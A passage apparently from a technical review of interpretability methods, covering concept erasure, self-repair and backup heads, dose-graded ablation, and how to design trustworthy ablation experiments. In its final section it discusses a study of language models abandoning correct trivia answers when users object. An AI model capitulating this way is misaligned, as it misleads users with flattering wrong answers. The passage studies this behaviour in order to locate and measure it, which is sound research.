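SAL and LEACE can both remove all linear information about part of speech, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE raised it by 1.04. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL does more damage to other features, and that using it alone would have overstated how much the model relies on part of speech. The increase under LEACE may also include some damage to other features.

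They call for tests on much narrower concepts that measure whether scrubbing changes the model's behaviour as expected. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran such a test on a small transformer they trained from scratch. Its three encoder layers read an English sentence, and its three decoder layers wrote a Japanese translation or a logical form. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. In the test sentences, they described nouns in other roles, such as the indirect object in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

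The full model translated 47.0% of these new sentences correctly, but Kumon and Yanaka found a subnetwork inside it that reached 91.4%. Scrubbing all information about phrase structure reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero. Scrubbing only the structure of phrases that describe indirect objects reduced it much less, even though the new sentences depend on that structure. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork also uses a shortcut that doesn't follow the grammar.

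Later layers could produce the same result by rebuilding the narrow concept from the remaining grammar. Kumon and Yanaka checked for this with a linear probe on the encoder's final layer. In almost every condition, the probe mislabelled at least one word in every test sentence. That is evidence against full recovery in the encoder, but the measure is strict because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. Accuracy per word would be more informative, as would the same test in the decoder.

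They also checked whether scrubbing damaged other information by training a classifier to translate individual content words from the encoder's output, a task that requires no grammar. In the full model, the classifier translated all the content words correctly in 90.1% of sentences before they removed phrase structure and in 88.8% after. In one subnetwork, the figure fell from 88.0% to 81.2%. Most word meanings therefore survived, but a newly trained classifier can adapt to changes in the vectors that the model's own decoder can't handle.

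### One direction everywhere, or a new eraser at each layer

A simpler way to prevent recovery is to find a direction at one layer and project it out at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* does this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because later layers could otherwise write the direction back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) projects its direction out at three points in every layer, including between attention and the MLP. That middle edit stops the MLP from receiving what attention in the same layer has just restored.

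This guarantees that the stream has no component along that direction wherever the hooks act, but the concept may lie along a different direction at another layer. Henry measured how much the difference between class means turns within the range of layers where a concept forms. The average cosine similarity between the direction at the start of this range and the one at the end was 0.285, where 1 would mean no change. Two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer had a similarity of 0.970, so estimation error can explain little of the turn. (The exact average depends on how finely the method divides the layers into ranges, and estimates at the start of a range are probably noisier.)

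With a cosine of 0.285, projecting out the old direction leaves

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.285^2} \approx 0.96$$

of the length of the new difference between class means. A linear probe, or a later layer, could still use almost all of it.

Refitting the eraser at each layer accounts for changes in the concept's direction between layers, and each LEACE fit makes the class means equal on the fitting data. But refitting deletes different directions at each layer, so the total edit is larger and more likely to put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Reusing one direction is suitable for testing a claim about that direction, such as that it controls whether a model asks a clarifying question, but testing a claim about the concept requires refitted erasers, or at least refitted probes to check that the concept isn't still encoded along another direction.

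### Choosing how many layers to edit

When part of speech is erased at only one layer, later layers may restore it, so a model that uses it constantly may show no loss. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use part of speech. Erasing it at every layer tests whether the model can work when no layer can read it linearly. But if an early layer uses part of speech to identify the subject of a sentence, the model may never identify the subject, and the final loss will include the effect on everything that depended on the subject. A large loss therefore doesn't show where the model used part of speech, or whether any later layer used it directly.

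Erasing at the last layers can also remove part of the answer. In a model that predicts the next word, the final vector at "the" already favours nouns and adjectives. Equalising the class means there gives each noun the same average score after determiners as after other words, apart from the effect of normalisation. This changes the output even if no later layer uses the determiner tag itself. Belrose and colleagues edited only the normalised copy of the stream that each block reads. This leaves earlier predictions in the stream itself, but it also leaves part-of-speech information there, which the output layer can read unless the researcher edits its input too.

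A compromise is to erase the concept at `L`, probe the later layers, and add another eraser only where the probes detect the concept again. If erasing at `L` alone has little effect but adding the second eraser causes a large loss, the model may have relied on the recovered concept. The second edit needs its own control, a random edit at the same layer with the concept still erased at `L`, because some of the added loss may come from editing the model twice.

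## Later components that offset an ablation

Later components can offset part of an ablation's effect, which is called self-repair. It can preserve a model's answer even if the erased information never returns. Researchers have mostly studied self-repair by ablating attention heads, whole layers or single neurons, not concepts. Their results still matter for erasure experiments, because erasing a concept also changes the input to every later layer.

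### Direct and total effects

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when later layers can respond to it, as in an ordinary intervened run. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its output from the clean run. A head that copies the right name straight into the output has a large direct effect, but a first-layer head may matter a great deal with almost no direct effect, because later layers use what it writes.

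Direct effects are easy to calculate because the final vector is a sum. If a component writes the vector $c$ at the last token, it contributes

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{c \cdot w_t}{\sigma}$$

to the logit of token $t$. Here $w_t$ is the column of the output matrix for that token, with the weights of the final normalisation multiplied in, and $\sigma$ is the number by which that normalisation divided the vector in the clean run. Keeping $\sigma$ fixed makes the contributions of all components add up to the logit.

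McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use these quantities to measure self-repair. They ablate the attention block in layer $k$ and add up the changes in the direct effects of everything after it:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{Attn}_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(\text{MLP}_l),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is a block's direct effect in the intervened run minus its direct effect in the clean run. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in that layer comes after the attention block. They call the result the compensatory effect.

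In a hypothetical example, head A adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer, and two later components change their outputs when a hook removes head A's output.

| Component | Clean run | After ablating A | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later head B | 0.3 | 1.1 | +0.8 |
| Later MLP | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The compensatory effect is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, which offsets 70% of the loss. A researcher who measured only the output would find an effect of 0.6 for a head that contributed 2.0. Head B offset the loss by adding more to the right answer, and the MLP did so by subtracting less from it.

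### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. They had found three "name mover" attention heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they mean-ablated all three at once to check that they had not missed any, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%.

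Wang and colleagues then measured direct effects again in the ablated model and found that other heads now raised the right name's score. They called the eight heads with the largest effects "backup name movers". In the clean run, four of these behaved much like name movers. The other four varied more, and one seemed to copy the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong name for this task. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them.

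The experiment in *The Hydra Effect* counts against that explanation. McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP block in turn at the last token, replacing the block's output with its output on 15 other prompts.

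For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a block should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In their sample prompts, ablating an important attention block made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention blocks hardly changed. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's top answer also lowered it less.

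Across all prompts, compensation followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. MLPs provided almost all the compensation for ablations at that layer, but attention accounted for a larger share for ablations at earlier layers. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes disable parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness even without dropout.

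### Normalisation and anti-erasure neurons

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, with up to a million tokens per model, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied between tokens. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of the self-repair.

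One mechanism needs no response from any head or MLP. It is the rescaling that normalisation applies when an ablation shortens the final vector. If nothing after the ablated head changes except the normalisation divisor, which goes from $S$ to $S'$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If the right token's logit is 10 above the average token's, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the ablation changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The 2% change in the divisor offsets almost two fifths of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda studied one late head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The divisor fell on 91% of those tokens when they resampled the head's output, on 99% when they set it to its mean, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

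They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Their list of findings describes this as a share of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because a few tokens with tiny direct effects would otherwise distort the averages badly, so they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

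In another mechanism, MLP neurons subtract part of what an earlier head wrote. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, the two together add $0.3x$. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of it. Llama-7B's MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, yet on over 40% of the tokens tested, the single most active neuron offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But which neurons do this varies with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

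Ablating a component can have a near-zero total effect because a later component always cancels its output or because a later component replaces that output when it is missing, and the result is misleading only in the second case. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component that writes $x$ and a later one that writes $f$, so that the output is $x + f$. If $f$ is always $-x$, the output is zero with or without the first component, so the first component never influenced it. If $f$ is zero in the clean run but equals the clean value of $x$ when the first component is ablated, the output also stays the same, even though the first component supplied all of it in the clean run.

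### An early head that later heads cancel

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case close to permanent cancellation in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. They followed the output $b$ of one head in the first layer through the residual stream $a$ with the projection ratio,

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

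which is 1 when the head's output is fully present and 0 when nothing remains along its direction. The ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where the attention block reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the early head's output.

To test whether the six heads were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the values these heads read but left it in the stream. The ratio after the block was then 0.91, so the later heads cancel most of the early head's output only when they can read it.

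This cancellation makes the direct effect misleading too. On a prompt containing "either on the top or on the", the early head's direct effect favoured "bottom" over "top". That effect hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. Over a sample of training text, the later heads removed about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the model's choice between its top two tokens. A direct effect much larger than the total effect therefore doesn't prove that a backup has hidden the component's importance, because later heads may cancel most of its contribution even in the clean run.

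### When either component is enough

Backup heads form an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough, so ablating components one at a time can miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also running the experiment in the opposite direction, which means starting from a corrupted run, where the model receives a similar prompt with a different right answer, and restoring one component's activation from the clean run.

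| Experiment | The answer needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate A in the clean run | The answer is lost | The answer survives |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | The answer is still missing | The answer returns |

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary with everything else intact, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient when the relevant information is missing elsewhere. Neither result implies the other. Restoring a single component can also miss its contribution when the answer depends on a second component as well.

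A successful restoration also provides little evidence about earlier layers. The restored activation comes from a run in which every earlier component worked normally, so it already includes their effects. Restoration can miss a backup head that is inactive in the clean run, because the head's clean activation contains only what it wrote while the name movers were working.

A researcher could run a similar test on an erased concept by scrubbing, for example, part of speech from the input of every block and then restoring it to one block at a time. If restoring it to either of two blocks brings accuracy back, each is sufficient, even though removing it from only one of them might not have changed accuracy.

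Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the problem to interaction terms in the effect that activation patching measures for a component. These terms depend on the states of other components. In GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects, components that matter only under certain conditions either had no visible effect or appeared more important than they were.

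### Treating an ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that much of what looks like self-repair comes from later components that already subtract from a signal in the clean model, and that ablating the signal weakens this subtraction. A single ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish this effect from a backup that switches on. The paper therefore varies the signal in steps.

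The paper's main experiments use four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judges whether a statement is true or false, and every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In each model, much of the verdict depends on one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core. Replacing their activations with those from the partner prompt lowered the model's preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

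For a core neuron with activation $a(x)$ on a prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Writing any value $v$ into the neuron then corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is +1 at the clean activation, −1 at the partner's activation, and 0 at their midpoint, which favours neither verdict. If the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 2 on its partner, the midpoint is $m = 3$ and the difference is $\Delta = 2 - 4 = -2$, so zero ablation has a dose of $2(3 - 0)/(-2) = -3$.

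| Value written | Dose on the first prompt | Dose on its partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −3 | +3 |

Setting the neuron's activation to zero moves it well past the value for the opposite verdict on the first prompt and triples the partner's own signal on the partner prompt. The neuron no longer distinguishes the two prompts because both now have the same activation, but that activation is far outside the range between their normal values.

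Mean ablation has an average dose near 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose for a single pair can still be large, because the formula divides by the difference between the pair's two activations. For example, with activations of 3.1 and 2.9 and a dataset mean of 2.5, the dose on the first prompt is −5. The largest dose in the paper's data had a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from the same kind of set randomly gives a dose near +1, which leaves the signal almost unchanged, or near −1, which reverses it. Some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda observed could come from such uncontrolled doses.

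### A straight line through the doses

The next step is to measure how a later part of the model responds to each dose. The paper examines single neurons, channels of attention heads and similar units, each of which writes along a fixed direction. It sets the core to a chosen dose and replaces the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner prompt, where the core has the mirrored dose. The resulting fall in the model's preference for the right verdict is the unit's contribution $E$. A positive $E$ means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution is roughly a straight line:

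$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The paper calls a unit with a negative slope $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. In an invented example with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.8$, the unit contributes −0.3 in the clean run, +0.5 at the midpoint and +1.3 when the core has its partner's value. Someone who compared only the clean run with an ablation at the midpoint would see the contribution change from negative to positive and might conclude that a backup had switched on. According to the line, the core's signal was already lowering the unit's contribution by 0.8 in the clean run, and the ablation removed that influence.

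Of 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical, because the paper selected units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

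A nonzero slope doesn't prove that the response is linear, so the paper also froze the fitted lines and tested them at two new doses, +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance there, depending on the model. Interpolating between the nearest measured points and fitting a slightly curved line both predicted the new values better. The results therefore show a gradual response that is nearly but not exactly linear. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the line overestimates it, so the formula doesn't reliably predict the effect of zero ablation at a dose of −3.

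The weights support the claim that the opposition exists before any ablation. The paper calculated how closely the direction a core neuron writes matches the directions each later unit reads. This measure ranked the units by slope size fairly well, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.82 in the four models. It doesn't predict a slope's sign, and it correlates with a unit's contribution in the clean run about as well as with the slope.

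The paper then tested GPT-2 small on indirect objects, using heads that earlier researchers had labelled. It varied the signal in two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these were labelled as backup heads. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress names the model is about to predict, and was almost three times the combined slopes of the five backup heads. Two other backup heads had no detectable slope. The tenth head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the paper also controlled the suppressing head.

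Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for the three neurons that the paper checked, one in each of three models. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30% comes from ablations and is a share of a different quantity, so the two figures don't conflict. Deleting a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but swapping in a partner's activation doesn't necessarily do so, which is why the low figure doesn't carry over to deletions.

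### Released opposition or a backup that switches on

The main experiments cover one task and take the verdict from one answer position, and the GPT-2 test adds only ten heads on a second task. The paper also acknowledges that its results don't rule out a component that barely responds to the core in the clean model and becomes active only after an ablation.

Such a component would be hard to find in advance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the clean model. GPT-2's backup heads, however, were partly active in the clean run, where together they contributed 0.57 to the preference for the right name. Their contribution rose to 1.68 after Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers. This increase fits both explanations, because a head can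 support the answer overall and still have a negative slope.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence that release and backup are separate responses. The paper reports two experiments on ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier information. In the first, removing these heads one at a time reduced suppression by later heads almost to zero and increased the net contribution from backup heads. The second left the retrieval heads running and removed their output only from the input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still subtracted less, but the backup heads barely responded, or contributed slightly less than before. Losing that direct input is therefore not enough to trigger the backup response. The response could still depend on the retrieval heads through other components, and the slopes in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* would include these indirect effects.

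Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may have such backups because several heads can do the same job, and the later ones do it only if the earlier ones haven't. In GPT-2, the backup heads move names on some ordinary text. They also began to do so on the indirect-object task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the earlier name movers receive. But the hypothesis doesn't fit every head, since the model did not seem to self-repair when heads that perform some basic copying tasks were ablated.

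### Testing for compensation

Comparing direct and total effects takes little compute and is one way to look for compensation after ablating a head near the output. However, it measures only the net response of later components. If one component offsets the loss and another performs worse because of the ablation, the two changes can cancel, leaving the total effect equal to the direct effect even though both components responded. A gap between the two effects can also come from cancellation that happens in every clean run, as in the GELU-4L case.

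The comparison is less useful for an erased concept. Removing a vector $d$ from the stream at the last token has a direct effect of $-(d \cdot w_t)/\sigma$, which may be tiny if part of speech matters only because later layers use it. In that case, the total effect comes almost entirely from changes in those layers' outputs, and subtracting the direct effect doesn't separate the effect of losing the concept from the compensation for it.

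Freezing later components shows which ones offset the ablation. The researcher records their outputs in the clean run and uses hooks to write them back in the intervened run. In the invented example, freezing head B at 0.3 raises the loss from 0.6 to 1.4, and also freezing the MLP at −0.8 raises it to 2.0. Gong and colleagues froze heads in GPT-2 after removing the name movers. The removal alone had lowered the preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight documented backup heads lowered it by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a researcher needs several random sets for comparison.

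Freezing later components can mislead in an erasure experiment because their recorded outputs come from a run that still had the concept. If a later head normally writes part-of-speech information, freezing that head puts the information back into the residual stream. Freezing also prevents later components' harmful responses to the erasure along with their helpful ones, so higher accuracy could mean either that the concept returned or that those components had been malfunctioning. Refitting a probe after the frozen component can help distinguish these cases.

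Freezing only the normalisation divisor doesn't restore any head's output. When Gong and colleagues froze only the divisor, the documented backups kept about 80% of the increase in their measured importance, so rescaling was not the main cause of that increase.

Ablating suspected backups together with the original component tests for redundancy. In GPT-2, removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. But the damage from two edits can also exceed that sum because the model tolerates one disturbance better than two. The researcher should also ablate the backups alone, and ablate the original component with other heads of similar importance.

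Gong and colleagues used a related comparison to find backups without knowing in advance which heads they were. They ranked every other head by how much more its ablation changed the output after the name movers were removed. The documented backups ranked high, with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the clean model. As a control, they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage caused by removing them. The AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly below chance, so the ranking depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much their removal disturbed the model.

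Even a careful search can leave redundancy undetected. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and the full model to test whether the two responded alike. The responses were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would produce the largest mismatch, they found differences of up to 87% of the model's original preference for the right name.

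Varying the strength of the ablation helps to distinguish released opposition from a backup that switches on. For two classes such as nouns and verbs, one can use a hook to write several values between the class means and measure a later component's contribution at each. A gradual change suggests that the component already responds to the signal in the clean model, whereas a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise suggests a switch. If the switch happens at a different value on each prompt, the average over many prompts may look like a straight line, so it helps to plot some prompts individually.

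The values should also stay between the class means, because beyond them the response may level off for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. A concept with more than two classes has no single dose scale, since each later component may respond to a different contrast between the classes. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, a researcher would have to vary one pair at a time.

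## Designing an experiment whose result can be trusted

Two studies from 2026 each projected one direction out of a chat model at every layer and measured whether the model's behaviour changed. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, from November, Saad Aamir and Muhammad Awais Bin Adil looked for a direction behind models' habit of giving up correct answers when a user objects. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, from August, Ali Jalal-Kamali looked for one behind a model's habit of asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The November study set a threshold that a direction had to reach before ablation, but only the August study ablated a random direction for comparison.

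### A pass mark before the ablation

In each episode of Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, a model answers a trivia question, the user objects, and the model answers again. A flip is a correct answer followed by a wrong one, and a hold is a correct answer that stays correct. They used 568 questions and four kinds of objection, each with five wordings: plain doubt, an appeal to an authority, distress, and an appeal to what other people think. They tested eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before collecting data.

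To find a direction, the researchers took the activation at the last token before the second answer. For each question on which the model sometimes held its first answer and sometimes flipped, they subtracted the mean activation before holds from the mean before flips. They then averaged these differences across questions. If they had pooled all the questions, the direction might have separated hard questions from easy ones instead of flips from holds.

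The direction then had to pass two tests. It had to distinguish flips from holds with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fit. It also had to beat directions fitted after shuffling the flip and hold labels among the episodes of each question. No direction from a model below 7 billion parameters passed both tests. Most beat the shuffled-label directions but fell short of 0.70.

A failure at this stage could mean that the model has no such direction or that the method can't find one. As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the same code to look for a direction that separates episodes with an objection from episodes without one. It scored 1.000 in all eight models. This result rules out a broken pipeline, but the test is easy because the two kinds of episode contain different text, so it is only weak evidence that the method could find a faint direction from the 17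 usable questions in the smallest model. The control also stops before the ablation, so it doesn't test that part of the code.

They then ablated the direction in three models, using questions reserved for this test.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flips without ablation | Change with ablation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
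| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (barely passed) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. The share of episodes in which the model didn't commit to an answer hardly changed (2.0% before, 1.5% after), so the model was mostly keeping its answers rather than giving no answer.

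Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's margin over the pass mark predicts whether removing it has an effect. Three models are thin evidence for that. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B excludes a drop of 4.8 points, but the one for Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't. Dividing the width of each Qwen interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 1.8 and 2.0 points, so the difference between the two effects, 2.7 points, has a standard error of

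$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 2.7.$$

The data therefore don't show that the ablation worked better in the larger Qwen model. Qwen2.5-14B also passed, at 0.720, and would have made a useful fourth case, but its ablation was postponed because of a spending limit.

They also treat the Qwen2.5-1.5B result as a negative control, arguing that a generally disruptive edit would have changed behaviour there too. But that edit was in another model, so it doesn't show what removing an arbitrary direction would do to Qwen2.5-7B.

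### A random direction that changes the text but not the behaviour

Jalal-Kamali used 100 prompts that ask for a slightly wrong tone in an ordinary situation, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question. A probe on its residual stream predicted which prompts would get one before the model wrote anything, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, still reached 0.72. Much of the information was therefore in the prompts, some of which are more ambiguous than others.

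For the ablation, Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into halves, fitted a direction at layer 40 on one half, removed it at all 80 layers and tested the model on the other half. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The table gives the number of clarifying questions.

| Edit | First test half | Second test half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
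| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

All three arms used the same prompts, so McNemar's test applies, which counts only the prompts whose label changed. In the first half, 14 prompts stopped producing a clarifying question and two started. If the edit had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 16 + 120}{2^{16}} \approx 0.004.$$

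In the second half, 18 prompts changed in the expected direction and none in the other, which gives $p = 2/2^{18}$, or about 0.000008.

Removing the random direction left the rate of clarifying questions steady but changed the wording of most responses, so the steady rate can't be due to the hook failing to run.

A change in wording is an easy criterion to meet, though, because one different token early in a response can alter everything after it. Jalal-Kamali also used a single random direction of the same length as a control. On average, such a direction accounts for only 1/8,192 of the squared length of this model's activations, and the fitted direction probably accounts for more. Several random directions matched for variance would be a stronger control.

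The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so both halves led to nearly the same edit. Ridge regression, another fitting method, separated the test prompts about as well on average, but its two directions had a similarity of only 0.29. A good score on new prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that another sample would give the same direction. Neither of the 2026 studies reports a refitted probe, so their results apply only to the directions removed.

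### Running both arms in the same code

Aamir and Bin Adil generated most of their text with a fast batched engine but needed TransformerLens to run the hooks. Someone in that position might save time by reusing the batched text as the clean run. With $Y$ for the flip rate, the comparison would then contain two effects:

$$Y_{\text{hooked, edited}} - Y_{\text{batched, clean}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{hooked, edited}} - Y_{\text{hooked, clean}})}_{\text{effect of the edit}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{hooked, clean}} - Y_{\text{batched, clean}})}_{\text{effect of the engine}}.$$

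Switching engines can change the results more than the ablation does. Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition loops in 13% of episodes when run in the hooked code, compared with under 1% when the batched engine ran the same weights. In a comparison across engines, the ablation would have appeared to cause about 12 percentage points of looping, more than twice the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this error by running both arms in the hooked code, where 94 episodes looped in each arm.

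Equal numbers of looping responses keep the comparison fair but still make it less informative. A looping response can't show whether the model would have held its answer, so the loops dilute any real effect. The near-zero result for Llama-3.1-8B comes partly from a model that wasn't working properly.

Arithmetic precision causes a similar problem. Researchers often run models in 16-bit formats to save memory. When Aamir and Bin Adil compared these with 32-bit arithmetic, only 88.4% of episodes kept the same label in bfloat16 and 89.6% in float16. They required 95% agreement, so they used 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

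Rounding has such large effects because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 represents only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.00 and 20.05 become equal. If rounding changes which token is picked, the model continues from different text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), the bfloat16 and float16 outputs of a 1.1-billion-parameter model matched on only 41% of prompts, although repeated bfloat16 runs matched exactly. Running the same bfloat16 weights in 32-bit arithmetic gave 42% agreement with the ordinary bfloat16 run, which suggests that rounding is the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs can also change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, and recommends 32-bit arithmetic for reproducible results.

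Using the same precision in both arms removes the systematic difference between them, but the output is still sensitive to small changes. Any edit, even an irrelevant one, will change which token ranks first in some near-ties, and so change some labels. Adding an arm with a random edit lets you measure how many labels change for this reason.

### Choosing what to measure

The logit difference is a good default when the answer is one token. Probability is harder to interpret because it has a floor and a ceiling. An edit that lowers the right answer's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged reduces that answer's probability from 88% to 50%, but only from 99.9% to 99.3%, or from 1% to 0.1%.

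*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows how a probability that is already near zero can hide a harmful effect. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make the right name less likely in the indirect-object task. Zhang and Nanda gave the model a corrupted prompt and restored one head at a time from the clean run. The right name's probability in the corrupted run averaged 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. They counted a negative effect as detected only if it was at least about 0.027 below zero. They therefore missed one of the two heads, which scored −0.022, but they detected both when they measured the logit difference instead. An erasure experiment has the same problem on prompts where the clean model already gives the right answer little probability.

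KL divergence doesn't have this limitation, but it would have picked up many of the irrelevant rewordings in Jalal-Kamali's random arm. It is more useful as a second measure, computed on unrelated text, to show how much else the edit changed.

Some behaviours appear only in a full response, so a person or another model must label the text to measure them, and the labelling can determine the result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aamir and Bin Adil found 15 questions on which only the emotional objection caused a flip and 37 on which only plain doubt did, an odds ratio of 0.41. When they also counted responses that committed to no answer, the ratio rose to 1.47, which reversed the direction of the effect, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. Many of the added responses had nothing to do with giving way; for example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends.

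Labelling errors also shrink effects. If a judge correctly labels a share $s$ of true flips and a share $t$ of true holds, and does so equally well in both arms, then

$$\text{measured change} = (s + t - 1) \times \text{true change}.$$

Aamir and Bin Adil used a language model as the judge, and one of them relabelled 200 responses to check it. Among the responses that both the judge and the researcher labelled right or wrong, the judge agreed with the researcher on 63 of 69 wrong answers and 70 of 84 right ones. At these rates, $s + t - 1$ is about 0.75, so a measured drop of 4.8 points would correspond to a true drop of about 6.4. This is only a rough guide because the 200 responses came from two smaller models.

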